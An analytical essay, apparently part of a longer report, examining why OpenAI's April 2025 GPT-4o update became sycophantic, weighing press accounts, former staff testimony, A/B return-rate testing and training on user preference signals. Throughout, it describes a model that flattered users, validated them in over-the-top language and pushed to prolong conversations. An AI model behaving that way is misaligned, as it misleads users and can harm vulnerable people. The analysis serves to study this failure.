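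Adler's alarm only makes sense if OpenAI did not want the flattery. He sees the April update as evidence that a company can write down what it wants and train something else, whereas someone who thinks OpenAI was deliberately maximising engagement would say the update behaved roughly as intended. Adler told Goldman that even a direct instruction might teach a model not to be sycophantic only "when it'll be obvious". That possibility also weakens the argument that the lack of an evaluation was the only problem. A basic test would very likely have caught flattery as crude as April's, but better-hidden flattery might pass and still reach users.

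Georgetown Law's brief, whose authors include former chief technologists of two American consumer-protection regulators, connects the release to a weakening of safety work at OpenAI over the previous year. It lists these events:

- In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. One of the team's departing leaders wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
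- In the following months, nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of such advanced systems reportedly left.
- In February 2025, OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool before publishing the safety report, and in April it did the same with GPT-4.1.
- On 10 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing.
- On 15 April, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks that it checks for before a release under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms.

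The list is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but only circumstantial evidence of why this release happened as it did. The dates are suggestive, especially for the two items from April, but most of the list concerns more powerful models or more dramatic dangers than a change of tone in GPT-4o. Shorter testing cannot have removed a sycophancy test, because the process had never included one, though a larger safety staff might have built one sooner. The removal of mass manipulation is closest in subject, but it came only nine days before the rollout began, when OpenAI had probably already trained the candidates.

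The brief's argument is about approval and weak safety checks. Its commercial premise is only that AI companies have an incentive to make products that users enjoy, and its discussion of training covers thumbs ratings. It does not mention return rates or trace the cuts to competition.

### What the former staff could have seen

Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years there, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025). That was about five months before the April decision, so he cannot have witnessed it. He had also moved on from testing by then. *Steven Adler*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, lists his last work at OpenAI as research on "personhood credentials", a way for people to prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy. He can speak with authority about how OpenAI tests for dangerous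 behaviour. But his statement that the company had run no evaluations for sycophancy does not corroborate the postmortem, because he was welcoming the company's own admission.

Adler had also criticised the industry before April. When he announced his departure from OpenAI, he called the race towards artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Readers might therefore discount his criticism a little. Still, he blamed missing tests and poor control over training, although a critic looking for the most damaging explanation could easily have blamed engagement.

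Lowe had already left OpenAI when it published its second postmortem, and his comment on the thumbs-based reward suggests that he learned of the reward from that document. Given his background, he would presumably have said so if he had seen OpenAI use thumbs ratings this way while he worked there. That he didn't weakly supports the view that the signal was new, but it isn't evidence about the period after he left. Schulman and Shear had also left well before April 2025.

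Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, eleven months before the update, but she has first-hand knowledge of an earlier episode. In 2020, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI was supplying its language model to Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Krueger tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use OpenAI's technology. Krueger and some others thought it was risky, while their opponents held that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

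Krueger told the reporters that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks", and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Unlike most of the criticisms, her remark is about return visits rather than approval. It is good evidence that people at OpenAI had discussed emotional dependence on chatbots years before the April update, which makes it harder to excuse the missing sycophancy test on the grounds that nobody had thought of the danger. But she was warning about a practice, and could not have seen whether OpenAI followed it when it trained or chose the April update.

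Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about daily active users in a New York Times essay in February 2026, after the newspaper's own investigation had described an internal goal for that metric in November 2025. Her remarks are therefore independent evidence only if they rest on something she saw or heard at work, and her former job alone doesn't show that they do. The goal also came from an October 2025 memo, six months after the update, so even direct knowledge of it would be little evidence of what drove the update.

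None of these former employees has given a first-hand account of why OpenAI released the April update. Their expertise makes some explanations more plausible, but they knew no more about the decision than other readers of the postmortem did.

### From incentive to cause

Without a witness, the engagement explanation relies on an inference. The argument is that OpenAI does better when people keep using ChatGPT, and people keep using a chatbot that flatters them, so OpenAI's desire for users produced the flattery. Hardly anyone disputes that OpenAI wants users, but experiments would have to show whether flattery brings people back. Even if it does, the conclusion does not follow, because a company can benefit from something that it did not cause on purpose or even notice.

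The inference could explain why sycophancy is not limited to OpenAI. The experts Goldman consulted described it as an industry-wide concern, and companies under similar commercial pressure might build similar models. But shared methods would explain this equally well, since most developers train their models on human judgements of answers.

The engagement explanation accounts less well for the timing. OpenAI wanted returning users in March 2025 just as it did in April, so that goal alone cannot explain a sudden change. The training recipe is known to have changed. Critics could answer that the pressure had been building over several updates, but they would then need evidence from the earlier updates as well.

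Further evidence that OpenAI wanted growth adds little to the case that return rates helped decide the April release, because nearly every consumer company has a target for user numbers. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone who starts out thinking the claim 50% likely might expect to find such a target with a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. Learning that OpenAI had one should then raise her estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. Testimony from an employee who saw the A/B results and says that return rates mattered would be stronger evidence. If she would expect such testimony with a probability of 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, hearing it instead should raise her estimate from 50% to about 89%.

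Someone who blames the evaluation gap can reply that the new reward, the missing test and OpenAI's trust in its figures are enough to explain the release without a growth motive.

The critics' best answer is that the gap favored flattery. Even if training mistakes made models too cold as often as too flattering, OpenAI would release only the flattering ones, because users dislike the cold ones and enjoy the flattering ones during an A/B test. Flattery would then reach the public without anyone at the company asking for it. Approval signals are enough to produce this effect, and return rates would strengthen it if flattered users come back more often.

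A sycophancy test would probably have stopped the April update if OpenAI had been willing to act on the result. But Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI habitually tests for particular problems and not for worrying behaviour in general, and he asks what would happen with the next failure that nobody has written a test for. Even with a sycophancy test in place, the A/B figures would still favour whatever users happen to like. Only people who saw the April figures can say how far they reflected return visits and how far they reflected approval.

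## The New York Times account of the release decision

Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, whose investigation appeared in November 2025, that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back each day to the version that became the April update. OpenAI itself had never said whether people returned to that version more or less often.

The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Many of those interviewed may have had nothing to do with the April decision, because the investigation also covers several years of OpenAI's history and nearly 50 users who had mental health crises. The reporters cite four employees on the A/B result behind that decision, three on a Slack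 channel about sycophancy, and one on what the testers thought. These groups may overlap, and the reporters don't say who saw the test data and who heard about it from colleagues.

### How OpenAI came to count return visits

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update and spoke to the reporters on the record. He had joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after working at Dropbox and Instacart, to help it develop products that would make money. In early 2023, he said, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it has since bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said. Until then, OpenAI had cared whether its researchers' demonstrations impressed people, and he recalled colleagues asking why it mattered whether anyone used the product.

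Hill and Valentino-DeVries give weaker sourcing for their next claim, that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become "an important measuring stick" by April 2025. They don't attribute it to anyone. The claim comes directly after the Turley interview and may well draw on it, but they don't quote him as saying that OpenAI compared the April candidates by their return rates.

Other evidence makes the claim easy to believe. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it tracks whether people return. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* mentions that the company also tracks hourly user retention to check whether Codex, its coding tool, has got worse. This use is sensible, since programmers who stop coming back within the hour have probably hit a fault. It also suggests that people at OpenAI habitually check return visits, even where flattery isn't a concern.

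Turley himself seems to regard the model as one of the main things that bring people back. Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), a set of unofficial notes on an interview he gave that August, records him dividing the sources of ChatGPT's retention into rough thirds:

- improvements to the model on the tasks people care about
- new capabilities, such as search and memory
- ordinary product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in

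If the notes are accurate, it would be odd if he ignored return rates when an update was up for approval. The notes aren't evidence that he wanted flattery, because the improvements he had in mind were meant to make the model more useful. He also argued that a subscription business has no reason to maximise time in the product, and quoted the investor Charlie Munger's line, "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." But a subscription business does have a reason to want people to return, so the line is a weaker defence of return rates.

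### From many candidates to HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe meant to improve its science, coding and "fuzzier traits, like intuition". OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some of its users. The reporters cite no source for these steps.

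OpenAI's second postmortem describes combining many small adjustments "into a single updated model which is then evaluated for launch". This suggests one candidate and a yes-or-no decision, whereas the reporters describe a contest between several. Both accounts can be right if engineers combine the adjustments in different ways to produce several complete models. The difference matters because the selection claim can be true only if there were other candidates HH could have beaten.

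If the reporters have the order of the tests right, return rates could only help decide among versions that had already done well on the other tests, including the safety tests. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so even a very flattering version could reach the A/B test.

HH was the "standout" there. According to the four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In May, OpenAI had said only that the people who tried the model seemed to like it. The employees' statement about daily returns is the first direct evidence that an engagement metric favoured the April update.

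The reporters don't say how far HH was ahead of the runner-up, or whether the other finalists were sycophantic too. If every finalist was trained with the new thumbs-based reward signal, they may all have flattered users heavily, and choosing another would have made little difference. But if HH was much more flattering than the rest, the A/B test selected the worst of them.

The contest gives user behaviour slightly more influence than a yes-or-no decision would. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* estimates that an ordinary A/B test provides a single bit of information per proposed update, because the company either adopts the update or doesn't. It also concludes that such tests had probably not shaped models much so far. Choosing one of five candidates provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is still very little compared with the feedback a model receives in reinforcement learning.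 The employees' testimony therefore helps explain why OpenAI released HH and not another version, but not how HH became so flattering.

### What a higher return rate can show

The reporters give no figures for the A/B test, so an invented example has to stand in. Suppose OpenAI gave the March version to 100,000 people and HH to another 100,000, and that 40.0% of the first group and 40.6% of the second came back the next day. Two groups of this size will differ slightly by chance even if the versions are equally good. The standard error of the difference, which measures the typical size of such chance gaps, is

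√(0.400 × 0.600 / 100,000 + 0.406 × 0.594 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022

The observed gap of 0.006 is about 2.7 standard errors. If HH had no real effect on return visits, a gap at least that wide in either direction would occur in about 6 of every 1,000 tests. OpenAI could be fairly confident that HH had raised the return rate, probably by between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points.

Testing several candidates makes it more likely that one will win by chance. Even so, if five candidates were all no better than the March version, the probability that at least one would beat it by 2.7 standard errors would be under 2%. The winner's measured lead will tend to exaggerate its true advantage, because candidates with lucky results are more likely to win.

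ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the same rates held for all of them, a rise of 0.6 points would mean three million more people coming back on a given day. A manager who cares about growth would want that very much, and so would one who believes that people return because ChatGPT helps them.

These managers can't tell from the test which of HH's qualities brought people back. Because OpenAI assigns users at random, a real difference between the groups must come from the model, but HH differed from the March version in many ways. It was supposed to be better at science and coding, and engineers had been working on memory. Turley had the same difficulty when ChatGPT took off in 2022. In *Nick Turley*, an unofficial transcript of the August interview on Lenny's Podcast, he recalls thinking, "people are retaining, but I don't understand why."

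OpenAI could have separated flattery from HH's other qualities with a larger experiment. It had a rough tool for the job, since it changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the release to make the model flatter less. It could have tested both versions with and without such a prompt. With invented return rates, the result might look like this:

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt discouraging flattery |
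|---|---|---|
| March version | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| HH | 40.6% | 40.1% |

Here HH's lead shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.1 once the prompt discourages flattery, so flattery would account for most of the lead. If the lead stayed at 0.6, people would probably be coming back for something else. The experiment needs more people because it compares two differences, each with its own chance error. To measure the 0.5-point drop with the same confidence as before, OpenAI would need about 1.1 million people, or roughly 0.2% of its weekly users, split into four groups of about 280,000. The result would still be imperfect because a prompt that discourages flattery may also make the model colder or more hesitant.

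A return rate covers only a short period, even when it rises for a good reason. Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*, the official page for the August interview, lists as a topic why ChatGPT's retention curve "smiles", meaning that some people leave and come back months later to use it more. BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) links the pattern to people discovering new uses for AI. A test run between the March and April releases could not have detected changes that take months.

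In March 2025, OpenAI had new reason to be careful about treating heavier use as a benefit. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people they recruited to use ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A rising return rate could therefore include more visits from people who were doing badly. The finding doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often.

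To address this, the researchers thought of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and three employees said that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI set the idea aside and returned to it only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The episode is modest evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Doubts about the study may have been reasonable, but a break reminder is easy to add, and the researchers apparently expected to have to argue for one.

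### Preference and return together

HH won on both preference and return, so the result doesn't show which of them OpenAI cared about. A company would have chosen HH whether it looked only at preferences, only at return visits, or at an average of the two. Telling these apart would require a split result, in which one candidate wins the comparisons and another brings more people back, and the reporters describe nothing like that.

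The two results aren't independent either, because people tend to come back to things they like. A version that wins on preference will often win on return visits as well. We would expect HH to have a higher return rate if return visits decided the release, but that rate would not be very surprising even if nobody had looked at it. The reporters don't quote any of the four employees as saying that the decision was based on return visits.

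The reporters also don't say whether "preferred" refers to side-by-side choices or thumbs ratings, both of which OpenAI's A/B tests collect. If it refers to thumbs ratings, HH was winning on a measure close to its own training signal. Return visits are further from that signal, so a higher return rate would then be the more informative result, and OpenAI's staff might reasonably have found it reassuring.

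### Model Behavior's objection and the Slack channel

HH still had to go through Model Behavior's vibe check. According to one member, the team said that HH "felt off". The reporters add that HH pushed too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in "over-the-top language". They don't make clear whether the team used those terms in April or the member did so months later, when the model's faults were widely known.

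The wording matters because OpenAI reports only a vaguer unease about the model's tone and style in its postmortem. If the team complained of over-the-top validation, it was describing sycophancy, whether or not it used the word. The postmortem contains nothing like the complaint that HH was too eager to keep talking. That complaint is the testers' only reported objection about holding people's attention, which OpenAI says is not its goal.

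The two accounts conflict most directly over a Slack channel. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team created it to discuss "this problem of sycophancy". OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". If the team opened the channel during the test to discuss HH's sycophancy, somebody had almost certainly noticed the problem by then. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say when the team opened it, and both statements could be true if it did so at another time.

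Suppose Model Behavior opened the Slack channel before it tested HH. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and a Slack channel is an obvious place for that. The testers could then have disliked HH's tone and reported just that, without connecting it to sycophancy. Neither account would be wrong, though it would be a little embarrassing for a team with a channel on sycophancy not to recognise a severe case.

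If the team opened the channel while it was testing HH, OpenAI's statement is true only on a narrow reading, in which messages between colleagues don't count as flagging a problem "as part of" a test. Most readers would have understood OpenAI to mean that nobody had identified the problem, so the statement would be misleading. If the team opened the channel after the release, the channel doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, and the reporters mentioned it at the wrong point in their story.

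The article's order suggests that the team opened the channel during testing. The reporters mention it after the vibe check and before the decision, and "this problem" most naturally refers to what was wrong with HH. But the same paragraph then mentions a researcher's 2021 warning about "sycophant models" and OpenAI's own recent guidance against sycophancy, so the reporters did not keep strictly to chronological order.

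The team's known role also makes OpenAI's version slightly surprising. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* describes Model Behavior as responsible for shaping the models' personality and reducing sycophancy. People with that job should recognize flattery when they see it. However, the article appeared after the April failure, which may have led the team to take on more of that work. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date the channel was created and its first few messages.

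If the date were earlier or later, OpenAI's description of the testing would not be misleading, but its decision to launch despite its testers' reservations would be no easier to defend. The channel bears on how specific the warning was, and so on how much blame the people who ignored it deserve.

### Metrics over vibes

The most quoted part of the account is the reporters' summary that, when the time came to decide, "performance metrics won out over vibes". They cite no source for this, describe no meeting and name nobody who made the decision. Turley was overseeing the update, but they don't say that he had the final word, or what Altman knew about the testers' objection.

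Even so, the override claim is one of the safest in the article, because the reporters had spoken to OpenAI's staff and the company had made nearly the same admission six months earlier. One lesson OpenAI drew was that it needed to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing".

But "performance metrics" is a broad term. HH had high scores for intelligence and safety and good results with users, all of which counted in favour of releasing it. Someone involved in the decision could have thought that a smarter model that passed the safety tests and pleased users should not be delayed because a few colleagues found its manner strange. That person would have overridden the testers, but not necessarily to increase engagement.

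### The inquiry after the rollback

On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Turley remembered thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." Various teams reviewed what had gone into HH and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, found that "the culprit" was giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

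OpenAI has been less definite in public. Its second postmortem, four days after the war room met, blamed a combination of changes and named user feedback as only one suspected contributor. The reporters don't attribute the simpler diagnosis to anyone, so they may have simplified a more tentative finding. It may also be what the teams believed on the first day, when they had probably not had time for the retraining that would show how much each change mattered.

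In the Times account, the teams blamed HH's flattery on training the model on what users liked, not on return visits. Return visits were among the results that supported releasing it. The reporters don't mention any inquiry into whether OpenAI should have been comparing candidates by return rate.

The New York Times reports that the main lesson OpenAI took from the episode was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Work on such tests was already under way, and OpenAI decided to speed it up. This fits OpenAI's mention of related research in the postmortem. People at the company had thought of measuring sycophancy before April but had not finished the work when HH was ready, so the missing test seems to have been a matter of priorities.

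OpenAI compromised by rolling back only to GG, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman complaining about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so his complaint also covered GG.

### OpenAI's reply and later versions of the story

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She defended the company's attention to return visits in almost the same words as OpenAI's August post.

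In the quoted reply, Wong confirms that return visits matter to OpenAI but doesn't address HH. She doesn't deny that the return figures favoured it or say what part they played in the decision. If OpenAI knew the four employees were wrong, it would have had good reason to say so, which makes their account a little more credible. But the Times may not have printed everything Wong said. An ordinary return rate also doesn't measure what is "healthy", which would need its own test.

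The Khaleej Times's republished copy of the article carries no correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* repeated the main points in February 2026 without mentioning a correction or a rebuttal.

The article's framing goes somewhat further than its evidence about April. It says that OpenAI "turned a dial" in 2025 that made usage go up, and that a series of updates increased usage, but it gives no figures or source for either statement. The dial metaphor suggests that someone chose to increase engagement and knew how to do it. The article's detailed account describes a less deliberate process, in which engineers tried many recipes and the company picked the one that did best. Its opening also says that OpenAI destabilised some users "inadvertently". The article's best evidence of a growth target is a "Code Orange" memo from October 2025, six months too late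 to have influenced HH.

Later retellings drop more of the uncertainty. In its first article on the investigation, The Decoder wrote that HH became the favourite in the A/B test "because users returned more frequently", leaving out that users had also preferred its answers. It added that management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics". In February, it reported that management had overridden the team's concerns because those metrics took priority, though the Times reporters had not named a manager or a motive. The February article also covers The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between answers. That training would have shaped the candidate versions before anyone compared how often users returned to them.

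## The Wall Street Journal account of training on user preferences

Two Wall Street Journal articles describe a longer practice of training GPT-4o on users' choices between answers. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a December article about OpenAI's rivalry with Google, gave new details of that training. Low (2025) reposted it on his blog under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) covered the training again in February, as OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o. The Greek news outlet To Vima republished that article.

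The reporters name none of the people who described the training, and they don't say how many there were. Their sourcing also varies from claim to claim in the December article:

| Claim | Whom the reporters cite |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices | People involved in model training |
| Versions trained heavily this way gained little on internal science and reasoning tests but did unexpectedly well on the ranking site LM Arena | People who worked on the model |
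| OpenAI paid close attention to LM Arena | People familiar with the matter |
| OpenAI's own comparisons produced an internal "win rate" | Nobody |
| OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users and celebrated it | Nobody directly, though the sentence before cites people familiar with the matter |
| The rise in daily active users was a "wow" bump | One person who worked on the model |
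| Engineers kept relying on user signals despite staff warnings | People who worked on the model |
| Relying on user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic | Nobody |

The February article attributes its account of the training to people who had "previously told the Journal" about it, so it is not independent confirmation. Some of them may also have spoken to The New York Times. The article discloses that News Corp, which owns the Journal, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. If the partnership affected the reporting, it presumably made the Journal gentler on OpenAI.

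### Training on users' choices

People at OpenAI called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed a user two answers to the same question, and the user picked one. OpenAI then turned these choices into a signal for post-training. The reporters don't explain what "local" means.

According to the copy in To Vima, the two answers were only "slightly different". When both contain much the same information, users can compare little except tone, length and layout, so their choices probably reflect style more than accuracy.

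One of the people involved described a two-step method. First, "you are training a language model to copy the users", so that it prefers the same answers they do. Then you can "stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". The first step produces a reward model, or preference model, like the one Lambert described.

In its postmortems, OpenAI blamed a different approval signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and mentioned side-by-side choices only as something it looks at in A/B tests. The Journal blurs the distinction a little by writing of "one-click feedback". A side-by-side choice is the cleaner measurement because the same user, in the same mood, judges both answers to the same question.

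### How a small preference becomes a habit

A preference model gives each answer a score, s, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(user chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the standard basis for a reward model, and *Users as Annotators* (2025), which is about comparisons made by users, presents the same formula. OpenAI has not published its own formula, so the calculations here illustrate the standard method and may not match LUPO.

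The predicted chance that users choose each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. If users choose the more flattering answer 55% of the time, the gap that reproduces their choices is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Training finds this gap by adjusting the preference model's scores to make users' recorded choices as probable as possible.

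At its reported scale, LUPO could detect much weaker preferences than that. With a million comparisons between flattering and candid answers, the standard error on the share choosing flattery is about 0.05 percentage points, so a 50.2% share for flattery would be four standard errors from an even split.

The score does not record why people chose as they did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth, because someone may reward a confident but wrong answer, and two reasonable people may disagree. A 55% preference for flattery could even come from two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences, one choosing it 70% of the time and the other 40%. A preference model that cannot distinguish the groups would learn a gap of 0.20 and apply it to everyone.

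In the second step, the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual method, in which training raises the score but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × s), where s is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

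Suppose a model starts out flattering users in 20% of its answers, and every flattering answer scores 0.20 more than every candid one. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22:

| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Users who only slightly prefer flattery can therefore end up with a model that flatters them nearly all the time. The table shows how often the model flatters, but not how the praise itself escalates, which Lambert's explanation covers.

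Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the shift depends on how mixed the model's behaviour was before training. Training has more agreeable answers to amplify in a model that sometimes agrees with a mistake than in one that almost always corrects it. Training on preferences would therefore do more damage to answers about business plans and personal beliefs than to answers about arithmetic, which fits the examples that users posted in April.

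They also find that stronger training can reverse the effect. Suppose every candid answer scores 1.0, while 95% of flattering answers score 0.8 and the other 5% score 3.0. Flattering answers average 0.91, so gentle training (β = 0.5) makes flattery very slightly rarer. But at β = 2 the few top-scoring answers dominate, and the odds of flattery more than triple. A company could therefore use the same preference model safely in several updates, then give it more influence and get a sycophantic update. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI.

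### LM Arena and the win rate

LM Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and it ranks models by these votes. OpenAI placed an anonymous version of GPT-4o there before release, and visitors liked it far more than the company had expected. After GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, it topped the rankings with record scores.

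The people who worked on the model said that versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. So better science was probably not what users liked about them. It might have been flattery, but it might also have been clearer explanations or better emails. A model can get much better at drafting emails without scoring higher on a physics test. Schechner and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with OpenAI's slower reasoning models, which were less suited to jobs such as drafting an email.

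LM Arena's visitors were not necessarily ChatGPT users, so the result suggests that the tastes OpenAI had trained for were widely shared. But like the people whose choices had trained the model, these visitors asked a question and immediately picked an answer. They also could not seek out an anonymous model again the next day. Success on LM Arena is therefore evidence that people approved of the model's answers, but not that they would return to use it.

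OpenAI ran similar comparisons of its own and used the results in its "win rate". The reporters don't define the term, but it is presumably the share of comparisons that a version wins. When a version has been trained on users' choices, a high win rate has the same weakness as the April update's good thumbs ratings.

This affects how to read the Times report that users preferred HH in the A/B test. The Journal reports that engineers used these signals in later GPT-4o updates but does not mention HH specifically. If HH was one of those updates, OpenAI had trained it for both kinds of approval, so its higher return rate was more informative than users' preference for it, whichever kind of approval the Times's sources meant.

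### Daily active users

OpenAI displayed GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards and promoted the figures to employees in town-hall meetings and on Slack, according to the text that Low reposted. The reporters write that training on user signals "significantly boosted engagement" by this measure. The person who worked on the model called the rise a "wow" bump, as opposed to a "small, statistically significant bump." In the February article, people involved in the training also say that colleagues credited GPT-4o with helping produce big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025.

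According to the Journal, OpenAI trained the model on which answers people chose and separately tracked how many people used the product. Neither article states that daily active users were a reward signal. Unlike a reward signal, a tracked usage figure affects the model only if someone acts on it.

Usage could still have shaped the training through the engineers who chose the methods. If they add a signal based on users' choices and daily active users rise, they may keep the signal or give it more weight next time. If they also drop methods that don't raise usage, training will gradually come to favour usage, even though it never rewards an answer for bringing someone back.

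The reporters come close to describing such a process when they write that GPT-4o's "success with users" led engineers to keep relying on these signals. But that sentence follows their account of LM Arena, so "success" may refer to votes there. They don't quote anyone saying that OpenAI kept LUPO because daily active users went up. Such a statement would be strong evidence for the growth claim, because it would connect usage figures to a particular training decision.

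It is also uncertain how much of the rise the method caused. The reporters give no figure or date for the "wow" bump and don't say what OpenAI compared. A company's total daily active users also grow when it adds features or attracts publicity, and Turley credited model improvements with only about a third of ChatGPT's retention. The mention of statistical significance suggests a controlled experiment. In an A/B test with groups of equal size, comparing daily active users is the same as comparing the share of each group that uses the product that day, which is close to the daily return rate that the Times's sources described. If the person was describing such a test, it is much better evidence that user signals brought people back than a rise in total users would be.

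Even a large, real effect might not have come from flattery, because training on users' choices may also have taught the model to write in a way that suited them.

### The staff warnings

Some employees warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, according to people who worked on it. The Journal reports that these warnings came before engineers decided to keep relying on the signals in later updates. It doesn't say who gave the warnings, who received them or what kind of harm the employees had in mind.

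These warnings concerned a training method, whereas the Model Behavior team objected to a finished model that "felt off". A warning about the method is more useful to a company because engineers can reduce the weight of a signal before they build the next version. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that it discovered its excessive focus on short-term feedback only after the rollback.

But the employees objected to overuse, which suggests that they accepted some use of these signals. The dispute may have been about how much weight the signals could safely be given, and engineers could reasonably have disagreed about that while the model was doing well. The reporters don't say that anyone dismissed the warnings for the sake of daily active users. The warnings therefore support only a weaker version of the override claim, that engineers kept using a popular method some colleagues thought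 risky.

### A longer history than one update

OpenAI focused its postmortems on what had changed in April, but the Journal's sources describe a practice that began much earlier. If the "prerelease versions" of GPT-4o they mention predate the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI was already training on users' choices about a year before the April update. The phrase could also refer to unreleased versions of a later update, which would mean the practice started more recently.

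The Journal's account may also explain where the earlier pressure towards flattery came from, which OpenAI left open. Training on side-by-side choices could have created it, and the thumbs ratings would then have added a second source of approval. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

But the longer history cannot explain the jump in April by itself. If OpenAI was also training on users' choices in March, that practice was common to GG and HH and can't account for the difference between them. Something else had to change, such as the weight on users' choices or the addition of the thumbs signal. The two accounts explain more together than separately, since the Journal describes where a standing tendency to flatter may have come from and OpenAI describes what let it become excessive.

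Flattery also might not build up from one update to the next. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, and it describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model. If each update did start afresh from that base model, it would not automatically inherit the flattery of the one before. Flattery could still carry over if engineers reused the same preference data or gave it more weight. Existing models also write some of the example answers used for fine-tuning, so if one of them were flattering, its style might carry over to the new model.

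According to the February article, GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI restored the March version, which supports the idea that the model had a standing tendency toward sycophancy. OpenAI had said that the restored version gave "more balanced responses". Both can be true, because a model can be much less sycophantic than the April update and still flatter people too much. Schechner cites no test or source for his statement, so it is not strong evidence of how sycophantic the March version was.

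### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user-feedback signals from becoming too powerful in later models. A spokeswoman added that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it "overly agreeable". Schechner and colleagues also report that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and put more resources into the problem. OpenAI used the same label in October for a push to speed up ChatGPT's growth, so it evidently treated both as urgent.

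The published reply does not dispute that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices, that daily active users rose or that staff gave warnings. OpenAI had not given up on the method, since Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo.

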